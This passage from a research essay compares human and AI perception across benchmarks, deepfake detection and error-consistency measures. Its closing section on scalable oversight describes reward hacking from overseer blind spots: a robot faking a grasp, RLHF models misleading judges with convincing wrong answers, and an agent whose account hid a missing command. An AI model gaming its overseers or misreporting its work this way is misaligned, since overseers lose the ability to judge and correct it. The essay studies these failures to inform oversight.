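| Colour (156) | 65.4 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 35.3 |
| Grids (81) | 92.6 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 29.6 |
| Written characters (484) | 53.9 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
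| Charts (475) | 78.7 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 39.4 |
| All 21 abilities (2,876) | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 42.2 |

GPT-6 Astra led on 11 of the 21 abilities, Qwen-3.8-Max on five and Seed-Evolving on two, with ties on the other three. Kimi K2.6 scored 23 points lower than GPT-6 Astra overall but higher at recognising characters. So these models can't all be ranked in a single order that holds for every ability either, although some pairs can. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on all 21. Some abilities had only ten questions, so a single answer moves the score by ten points, but character recognition had 484 questions.

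HumanSightBench includes only questions that people get right, so a model can beat people only on other kinds of test. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 851 questions about charts, mostly from tests designed for people. The best model, the now outdated GPT-4V, did worse than people on most types of chart but better on some questions about pie charts, bubble charts and stacked area charts. The gap varied between chart types by more than chance would explain, but any one of these three wins could still be due to chance. If the wins are real, GPT-4V and the average person were incomparable even at the narrow task of reading charts.

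### Losing the line

Following a line is one of the simplest things that people do better than models. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew a single black spiral with eight dots of different colours along it and asked models to name the colours in order. (A VLM, or vision-language model, is a multimodal model.) They made the task harder by winding the spiral more tightly, without changing the length of the line or the number of dots. Ten people had 20 seconds per picture to do the same task. The table gives the percentage of spirals for which all eight colours were named in the right order.

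| | Loose spiral | Medium | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 91.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 69.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the tight spirals, five of the six models most often went wrong by jumping to a dot on the next turn outwards and continuing from there. Models made a similar mistake when tracing wires on a circuit board, even though none of the wires crossed. The best model traced 76.7% of the wires correctly, and jumps to a neighbouring wire made up 40% to 54% of each model's errors.

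Hong and colleagues ran every model three times. When two runs of a model failed on the same spiral, both gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Eight colours can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so random errors would almost never match. The models' errors on tight spirals are therefore systematic, and anyone who checks an answer by asking the same model again will often get the same mistake.

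When GPT-5.4 could reason in text before answering, its score on tight spirals rose by 55.5 percentage points, but most of the other models gained little. In their written reasoning, the models described the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but on tight ones they tried to reconstruct the spiral from estimated centres and radii. Giving them step-by-step tracing instructions made little difference. The models could write sensible instructions themselves, so not knowing the procedure was not why they failed.

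### Was it the eyes?

A wrong answer about a picture can also come from a stage after perception. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to find the stage at which four small open models went wrong, using questions that need both sight and knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to.

They first checked whether the model recognised what was in the photograph. If the photograph showed a pale tussock moth, the model had to answer "yes" when asked whether it was one, and "no" to three other names. A model that failed had not recognised the moth. If the model passed but had got the original question wrong, the researchers asked again with the moth's name in the question. A correct answer this time meant the model had learned the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. A second wrong answer suggested it had not learned the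 fact. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Famous people, places, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to recall the fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, but failed even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most failures therefore came after recognition. Vo and colleagues also blurred and compressed photographs until the models stopped recognising the subject. Because they chose how many of these cases to include, that part of the study cannot show how often poor image quality causes errors.

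The labels are rough because confirming the right name is easier than coming up with it, and a model may recognise a moth too vaguely to retrieve facts about that species. The proportions also come from questions that depend on knowledge. HumanSightBench excludes such questions, so models' failures on it are more likely to involve vision, although a model can still misread a question or lose count while reasoning.

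### Four ways to go wrong

Splitting a picture into patches is one likely source of trouble. In the Qwen3-VL models, a spiral image of 640 by 640 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 40 patches, and the encoder starts with a separate vector for each. At this point a patch's vector may describe a piece of black curve, but it does not specify which other patch the curve continues into. The network has to work that out through attention, which updates each vector with information from the others and gives more weight to those it scores as relevant. If another line runs alongside, a nearby patch with an almost identical piece of curve may get the weight instead.

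Hong and colleagues tested this with straight lines on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model whose internal vectors they could inspect. They trained a simple classifier to identify each dot's colour from its vector, as other researchers had done with race in disease-detecting models, and it was always right. They trained another to predict the colour of the next dot along the line, for which guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

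| Picture | Model traces the line | Classifier predicts the next dot |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 100% | 57.0% |
| One neighbouring line | 98% | 48.4% |
| A neighbouring line on each side | 28% | 36.6% |
| The same neighbouring dots, but no lines joining them | 99% | 46.6% |

The model gets lost when there is another line to follow. The last row shows that clutter alone does not cause the failure. Information about what comes next also weakens in the encoder, before the language model receives anything. But the classifier can miss information that the model uses. With one neighbouring line, the classifier was right less than half the time, while the model was almost always right. The classifier's scores may therefore indicate where the trouble starts, but they don't measure how much the model can work out.

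Lost resolution is a separate problem. If a service shrinks a picture before the encoder receives it, small details may disappear. A zoom tool can recover them from the original, but the model has to look in the right place. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) gives a formal argument about the cost. Suppose that an object is recognisable only when the picture is shown at a scale of at least S, and that each patch covers m by m pixels. Viewing an area V of the original at that scale takes

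V × S² / m²

patches. If the model never views the object's location at that scale, its answer is equally likely to be "yes" whether or not the object is there. To be sure of finding an object that could be anywhere, the model must view the whole picture at scale S, either at once or in crops, and the crops cost at least as much in total. An object half as wide needs twice the scale and so four times as many patches.

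Models do not always search images well, either. *ViRA* (2026) reports that DeepEyesV2, a model with a zoom tool, zoomed in on 75.2% of images, but its last crop contained the target object in only 5.7%.

Low resolution does not explain the models' poor results on the spirals. No patch contained more than one dot. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width and height of the tight spirals, GPT-5.4 went from 20.3% to 22.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 48.3% to 47.0%. Kimi K3 improved the most, from 8.7% to 16.0%.

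Models sometimes give the likely answer instead of the correct one, even when the detail is clear enough. One HumanSightBench picture has a speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four leading models, with three tries each, all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", which is a sensible word for a jagged bubble. This tendency helps with reading a smudged sign but causes errors in proofreading. *ViRA* tests for it with altered photographs. In some of its examples, commercial models zoomed in on the altered object and still gave the answer that was correct for the original photograph, so a sharper picture would not have helped.

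Finally, a network may contain the information but fail to use it. For example, Vo and colleagues' models could recall some facts only when given a name, and Lee and colleagues brought out a model's point-matching skill by retraining only the projector.

In *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's perception without training it further. Before the model produced each piece of its answer, they sent its internal state back through the layers that attended most to the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the score from 79.0% to 82.3% on a test of visual patterns that models tend to confuse, and from 69.0% to 69.9% on questions about everyday scenes. But repeating randomly chosen layers also gave 69.9% on the everyday scenes. The extra computation seems to help a little, but there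 is little evidence that the gain comes from attending to the image again.

### Are the gaps closing?

Some of these results may not last long. Scores on *BabyVision*, a test that Chen, Xie and colleagues published in January 2026, have since changed a great deal. Its 388 questions cover basic visual skills that do not depend on language. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, no model got more than 20.5% of the questions about counting 3D blocks right, while people got them all right.

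The developers Kimi (2026) and Qwen report the newer scores, and Alibaba Cloud reports one for the older Kimi K2.5. In the table, "with code" means the model could write and run programs while answering, for example to enlarge part of a picture or measure its pixels.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.5: 14.2% | Fable 5: 90.5% with code |
| GPT | GPT-5.2: 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.9% with code |
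| Kimi | K2.5: 36.5% | K3: 85.7% with code |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Qwen3.6: 28.9% | Qwen3.8: 65.7%, or 85.6% with code |

The gap between adults and the best model shrank from 44 points to less than four in about half a year. Only the Qwen row separates the effect of a better model from the effect of using code. A new model of the same size gained 37 points without code, and code added another 20. Whether the second gain counts as better vision depends on whether we treat the perceiver as the model alone or the model with its code. A model that finds the end of a line by running a program over the pixels has not learned to follow lines the way people do, but a user who only needs the answer may not care.

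Handling images better improves some skills much more than others. *ResVision* (2026) changes how images are resized and lets models inspect parts of them without losing the context. The table gives average scores for four models.

| BabyVision skill | Usual input | With ResVision |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar things apart | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Recognising patterns | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| Understanding space | 39.7% | 68.1% |
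| Tracking lines and shapes | 40.0% | 50.7% |

Tracking improved least, as we would expect from the spirals, where doubling the resolution helped little. Still, better models can make progress on it. Claude Fable 5 missed only about 37 BabyVision questions, so it must have solved more than half of the 83 on tracking. In HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the 25 line-tracing questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 21. Counting improved less between these two models, from 14 to 36 of 131 questions.

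The HumanSightBench results are also a reason not to read too much into the BabyVision scores. GPT-5.6 Sol came within about five points of adults on BabyVision but solved only 37.2% of HumanSightBench. Part of the difference may be due to code, which Su and colleagues do not mention giving to any model, and part to the removal of easy questions. But the model clearly still lacked some of what adults use to answer such questions. In July 2026, models were also far from solving PerceptionBench, Kimi's own collection of basic perception questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 59.7%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2%. Su and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and none of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2, so the newest models may have closed more of the gap.

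Models can also get most single details right and still be unreliable on a whole picture. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe 1,038 crowded images and gave no credit for a description that got any essential fact wrong. Each image had about four such facts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all four right only 66% of the time. The top two models scored 70.1% and 69.9%. The paper gives no human score for the same task, and people asked to describe a crowded image in full would surely leave things out too.

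A test built from the failures of current models will nearly always start with low scores that then improve, as BabyVision's did. The improvement could mean that models are running out of blind spots, or only that developers have fixed the ones somebody wrote down. Better evidence would be how hard it has become to find new failures. Ten months after BabyVision, Su and colleagues could still collect 2,876 questions that people found easy and models did not reliably solve. If they had published how many candidates they discarded, and the next team did the same, we could see whether such questions are getting scarce.

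## Within one task, does the ranking hold from case to case?

On HumanSightBench, the leading model changed from one ability to the next. Within a single task, such as recognising objects or spotting fake videos, one perceiver might still perform best in every case. Recent studies have tested people and models on both tasks and reported results separately for each kind of picture or video.

### Objects in distorted pictures

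Researchers used to test classifiers on unfamiliar pictures by adding blur or noise. Models now train on huge collections of web pictures, many of them already blurred or noisy, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur online. It applies each one at five strengths to photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and chairs. "Mosaic" rebuilds a photograph out of pieces of other photographs with similar colours, "glitch" slides parts of it sideways, and "vertical lines" redraws it in short strokes. The other three overlay a checkerboard of light and dark squares, geometric shapes, or small patches of other photographs, called stickers.

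Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened booth. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing would score about 6%. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" below is the best of about six. The last column gives the highest score among the 18 models whose results Li and colleagues list in full.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02-L, one of the models | Best model |
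|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |

On the first three distortions, the best person and the best model are within five points of each other. Each student judged 300 pictures per distortion, so chance alone could shift a score by about five points. On the other three distortions, the best model is far ahead.

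The ranking can change with the strength of a distortion. EVA02-L beat the average student on all six distortions when results were averaged over five strengths, but at the strongest level of vertical lines, people did better than every model.

That exception depends on what the models were trained on. Li and colleagues trained another model, the large classifier ViT-H, on pictures with these distortions, and its score on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The best person averaged 55.3% over all five strengths, so the trained model must be well ahead at the strongest one. The students had not practised on these distortions, because their warm-up used different ones.

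The students also had only 2.5 seconds per picture. A person can make about ten fixations in that time, which is enough to look around a picture but not to study it. Nobody tested whether the students would have done better with a minute per picture, so we know only that the models did better than people who had little time.

Some of that lead may come from the background rather than the object. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suggest that models use the background that remains visible. A model that recognises a boat from the water around it would score well on this test but might miss a boat on a trailer.

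Models differ just as sharply from one another. Two of them, BEiT-v2-L and a version of ViT-L, are almost equally accurate on undistorted photographs, at 87.4% and 88.3%. When stickers covered part of the object, BEiT-v2-L scored 43.8% and ViT-L 22.4%. With geometric shapes, which hide about as much of the object, BEiT-v2-L scored 11.8% and ViT-L 55.4%. Even within the task of recognising partly hidden objects, which of these two models is better depends on what hides the object.

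### Spotting deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording of a person generated or altered with AI. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used 271 real clips of one person speaking and 2,420 imitations from seven video generators. Some generators were given a written description of the real clip, and some were also given its first frame. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. They called 52.6% of the imitations fake, but also 24.0% of the real clips.

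The researchers ran nine automatic detectors on the same collection. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 set of videos with swapped or manipulated faces. The detectors are scored by the area under their ROC curve (AUC). We can estimate people's AUC as (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, though this may understate their ability somewhat because they could answer only "real" or "fake". The table shows two of the nine detectors.

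| Generator and release date | Fakes people caught | People, AUC | PwTF-DVD, AUC | GenD-PE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (January 2026) | 76.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Wan 2.6 (December 2025) | 75.2% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Kling 3.0 (February 2026) | 58.5% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Wan 2.2, from text (July 2025) | 52.1% | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Veo 3.1 (January 2026) | 47.5% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
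| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 33.6% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame (March 2026) | 25.2% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

People could hardly tell the LTX clips in the last row from real ones. They called 25.2% of the LTX clips fake, and 24.0% of the real ones. Yet all nine detectors scored above 0.6 on the LTX clips. The order reverses for Grok Imagine, where people caught three quarters of the fakes while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5. The ranking among detectors also changes. PwTF-DVD is far better than GenD-PE on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text, and far worse on clips from Veo.

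A score well below 0.5 means that a detector picks up a difference between real and fake clips but labels them the wrong way round. One detector, Effort, scored 0.14 on Grok Imagine. Given one real and one fake clip, it rated the real one as more suspicious 86% of the time. Someone who knew that every fake came from Grok Imagine could reverse Effort's answers and do better than the volunteers. But on clips that another generator, HunyuanVideo, made from text, reversing the answers would lower Effort's score from 0.69 to 0.31.

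Switching to a different collection can also reverse the ranking. A detector called DFD-FCG scored 0.94 on CelebDF++, an earlier set of face swaps and talking faces, compared with about 0.75 for the volunteers' answers. On DF26, the detector scored 0.50, compared with about 0.64 for the volunteers.

Much of the detectors' trouble came from outdated training. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on real clips and just 71 generated ones, the official-statement clips from HunyuanVideo, then tested it on other kinds of clip. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo, but fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on LTX clips made from a first frame. The retrained detector beat the volunteers' estimated score on all ten combinations of generator and method, although its lead on Kling could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that a detector could outrank untrained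 viewers across current generators. It does not prove dominance, because one ROC curve can have a larger area under it than another and still cross it.

People seem to do much better in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, where Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 271 people with ten detectors dating from 2018 to 2023. People had a mean AUC of 0.93, against 0.72 for the best detector, and were ahead on every group of fakes. But the researchers averaged about 17 people's ratings of each clip before calculating the AUC, so 0.93 is the score of a crowd, and one viewer would do worse.

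The study also shows that applying a threshold to ratings can hide how well people tell fakes from real clips. On the newest group of fakes, the crowd's averaged ratings gave an AUC of 0.91. When the researchers turned those ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, the verdicts identified only 47.5% of the fakes, with no false alarms. The crowd could distinguish most of the fakes but was reluctant to call them fake.

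One generator in that study, AniFaceDiff, was the easiest for people and the hardest for the detectors. People scored 0.99 on its clips, and no detector scored above 0.56. Ranking the generators by how convincing they are would therefore give a different order for people than for detectors.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that newer fakes were not harder for people to spot in still pictures of faces. They tested 524 people on five generators, and each person judged real faces and fakes from one generator. The table combines the study's two groups, before either had any training. Guessing would score 50%.

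| Generator | Year | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% |

People found faces from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, the hardest to spot as fake. Guo and colleagues think this is because the two newest generators make faces that look too polished, whereas StyleGAN2's flaws are small and local. They ran no detectors on these pictures, so the study doesn't show whether the order of difficulty would be the same for machines.

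Training changed people's results much as it had changed GenD-PE's. A short lesson about Stable Diffusion's flaws raised people's score on its pictures from 89.4% to 97.4%. A general lesson about fake faces lowered the score from 88.0% to 81.2%, perhaps because the lesson taught people to look for flaws that these pictures lacked.

### Error consistency

So far the cases have had names, such as "stickers" or "Veo". Two perceivers can also differ on individual items that nobody has sorted into kinds. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far they fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is

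κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of items that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If two perceivers are each right on 90 of 100 items, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

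| Errors they share | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The two imaginary radiologists, one of whom missed only wrists and the other only ribs, belong in the bottom row.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of items on which one perceiver copies whether the other is right or wrong. On the remaining items, the copier is assumed to be right at random, with the same accuracy as the other perceiver. A κ of 0.44 is what we would expect if 44% of the outcomes were copies.

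The measure, κ, depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a truck, κ counts that as agreement.

### When there are few errors to compare

Error consistency becomes hard to interpret when either perceiver is almost always right. If both perceivers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, observed and expected agreement are equal, so κ is 0 regardless of which cases the other gets wrong.

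κ can't be high when a model is almost perfect and a person makes many more errors. Suppose a person is right on 90 of 100 pictures and a model on 99. Their agreement is highest if the model's one error is on a picture the person also got wrong. Observed agreement is then 0.91 and expected agreement is 0.892, so κ is only 0.17. If the model's error is on a different picture, κ is −0.02, so a single picture determines whether κ is above or below zero.

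A model can therefore score as less similar to people simply because it is more accurate. Klein and colleagues advise researchers to choose pictures on which accuracy is around 75% and to avoid any on which it is above 90%.

### Are better models less like people?

This ceiling matters for LAION-C, where Li and colleagues compared the models' errors with the students'. Their paper gives the range of κ as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that better performance now indicates "less human-like" vision.

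Their own comparison suggests that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, but not that they have become less so, since the range is about the same as earlier work found for older models. The highest possible κ is also very low for some distortions. On the checkerboard pictures, one leading model was right 97.2% of the time and the average student 53.1%, so κ could not exceed 0.06 even if the student also made every error the model made. Because only one student saw each picture, nobody can calculate how well the students' errors matched one another's.

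*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. The people were right 71.9% of the time, and the agreement between pairs of them, corrected for chance, averaged κ = 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people on average, but only four of those matched or exceeded 0.489 in their agreement with people.

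| Perceiver | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP, an image encoder | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 differ by one silhouette in accuracy but by 0.2 in κ, so we can learn little from a model's accuracy about whose mistakes it makes. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to have slightly higher κ, with a rank correlation of 0.38, which is not the trend the paper's title suggests. The individual values are also rough because there were only 80 pictures, and the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's score includes the human average.

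The people in that average differed widely. Their accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, and κ for a pair of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine together, just as they had compared each model with all ten, and κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 31 scored above 0.313. Most of these models made mistakes that were less typical than the average person's, but no less typical than those of the least typical person.

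Part of the remaining difference may come from how much visual detail people and models receive. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used distorted pictures that people had seen for only 200 milliseconds each. In that time people take in mostly coarse shapes, whereas the model receives every detail. The researchers blurred the pictures before giving them to a model trained on captioned web images, and did not retrain it.

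| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original pictures | 78% | 0.28 |
| Model, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 |
| People | 72% | 0.43 |

Blurring removed more than half of the gap in κ. The accuracies were already close enough to allow a κ of up to 0.84, so the difference in accuracy probably had not kept κ at 0.28. Wolff and colleagues also tried a filter based on older measurements of which details people can see at a glance. It raised κ to 0.365, nearly as much as the best blur, without being tuned to these pictures.

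This is good evidence against the view that a powerful model must make mistakes unlike a person's. The same network's errors became much more like a person's once its input was closer to what a person receives. But its accuracy fell by six points, and Wolff and colleagues think some such trade-off is unavoidable. They calculated the highest κ that any model could reach on this benchmark at each level of accuracy. This maximum peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of about 67%, then falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Part of that fall comes from the formula for κ, but a model that gets right what people get wrong must also be using information that people miss, or using the same information better.

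Which models err most like people depends on how hard the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They compared convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image; vision transformers, which relate patches of an image through attention; and models that had learned from images and text together. They scored each model on κ and on how often it gave the same wrong answer as a person.

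The convolutional networks' errors were more like people's than the transformers' errors were when the distortion was mild, but less like people's when it was severe. The models trained with text did well in both conditions, but no model matched people as closely as people matched one another. Xu and colleagues note that differences in training, not only in design, could explain these results.

People's agreement with one another also fell as the pictures got harder. Under mild distortion, people tended to get the same pictures wrong, often with the same wrong answer. Under severe distortion, their errors varied more from person to person. At the most extreme levels they were only guessing, which left almost no shared pattern of errors for a model to match.

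## Which oversight methods assume that perceivers can be ranked?

The people and models compared so far did not affect one another. In oversight, training makes a model do more of whatever its overseer approves, so the overseer's blind spots can shape the model's behaviour. Several of the main methods for scalable oversight rely, to different degrees, on the assumption that we know how the overseer and the model rank as perceivers.

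### Outputs that look the same

Let y be an output, such as a robot's movement or a written diagnosis. V(y) is its true value, and g(y) is what the overseer perceives of it. The overseer can reward only what it perceives, so the reward has the form

R(y) = r(g(y)).

If two outputs look the same to the overseer, then g(y₁) = g(y₂), and both get the same reward however much V(y₁) and V(y₂) differ. A better r doesn't help, because g has already removed the difference.

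When two outputs earn equal rewards, training pushes a model towards the worse one only when it is easier to produce. Suppose a robot earns one point whenever it seems to be holding a ball. A real grasp succeeds on 30% of attempts, while a movement that only looks like a grasp looks right on 90%. Training will favour the fake, which earns an average of 0.9 points per attempt against 0.3 for the real grasp, unless the overseer can see the difference and gives the fake nothing.

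This can happen even if the robot has no notion of cheating, as long as two of its movements have different results. But a model can't exploit a difference that never affects what it does. If a medical model and its overseer both confuse two diseases, the model will recommend the same drug for both. It will harm some patients by mistake, but no reward can teach it to target them.

Some of an overseer's errors do much more damage than others. Suppose that a behaviour truly succeeds with probability p, and that the overseer rejects a share n of the successes and accepts a share f of the failures. The behaviour's average reward is

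p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f).

If n and f are the same for every behaviour and add up to less than one, errors narrow the gap in average reward between behaviours, but the one that succeeds more often always gets more. With n = 10% and f = 5%, a behaviour that succeeds 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.56, and one that succeeds 10% of the time gets 0.135. But if the worse behaviour falls in a blind spot, so that the overseer accepts 70% of its failures, its average reward rises to 0.72, and training reinforces it more than the better one.

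*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes training models to operate a computer, using a vision model's verdicts as the reward. According to the paper, wrongly accepted failures are particularly harmful because they reinforce bad behaviour, whereas wrongly rejected successes mainly slow learning. The method corrects the rewards for the vision model's measured error rates. However, a correction based on average rates can't remove a blind spot that covers only some behaviours.

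### Who can tell good from bad

What oversight can do depends on whether the overseer, the AI, or both can perceive the difference between a good output and a bad one. If both can, ordinary feedback can work, as long as the overseer takes the time to look.

If the overseer can perceive the difference between good and bad outputs but the model can't, the overseer can still reject the bad ones. The model will learn little from the rewards, though, because it can't connect them to anything it perceives. More training may give it the missing ability, as it did for point matching in Lee and colleagues' model.

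If only the model perceives a difference, looking harder won't help the overseer. Banerjee and colleagues warned about this situation, in which a radiologist can't notice a model misusing race. The overseer needs other information, such as patients' records, or an instrument that makes the difference visible.

If neither the model nor the overseer perceives an error, the model can't aim for it and the overseer can't correct it. Both can learn of it only from its consequences. Further training may then teach only the model to perceive the error, leaving the overseer worse off.

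When the overseer is a model, people may see what it misses. *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI judges for computer tasks, includes a run that several judges accepted although the human label marks it as a failure. Adding judges doesn't help if they share the mistake. In another case, a required command never appeared on the screen, but the agent's account of its own work hid this. In a third, a spreadsheet result was zero although the source data, in plain view, were not, and a plausible formula and a successful save hid the error. An agent trained on verdicts that accept such runs would learn to produce more of them.

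### The hand in front of the camera

An early case of this problem came from robotics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them the usual score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network called a reward predictor learned to give each moment a number that explained these choices, using the formula

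P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Meanwhile the program learned to maximise the predicted reward, and people compared new clips as its behaviour changed. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

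The formula puts all behaviour on a single scale. People could also say that they could not compare two clips, but the researchers left those answers out of the training data. They kept the answer "equally good", which a single scale can represent.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the robotics tasks to suit what people could see. The standard versions penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torques directly. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a factory that wanted to limit joint wear could not have taught the robot to do so by having people judge videos.

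OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like grasping from the camera's viewpoint. The people judging the clips could see both the hand and the object, but they could not estimate depth well enough to tell that the two were apart. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. Before choosing this fix, somebody had to find out that the overseers lacked depth information.

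More feedback of the same kind would probably not have been enough, because a fresh clip of the hand would have looked like another successful grasp. More feedback does help with failures that people can see. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons can correct this because anyone watching can see that no one is scoring.

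### Convincing answers and correct ones

Developers now train language models with a descendant of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text or solution to a programming problem. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but not at the tasks. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that repeats one pair of their results, performance as people judged it rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8.

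These figures may not be reliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. One experiment with the bugs corrected found no evidence for the original claims. The post disputes whether the study showed models learning to mislead people, but does not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

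*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model used more of all four kinds of misleading talk that the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

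This shows that approval and honesty diverged, but not that the evaluators were unable to perceive the problem. An attentive reader can spot a weasel word, but would have to check the product to assess an unverified claim about it. Only the unverified claim is like the robot's hand, where the overseer lacks the information needed to judge.

Approval can also be too low. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right instead of seeming right, it became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, so judges chose "unsure". The doubts about the code call for caution here too, but the result makes sense because the reward didn't encourage the model to explain itself well.

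### A model between two groups of people

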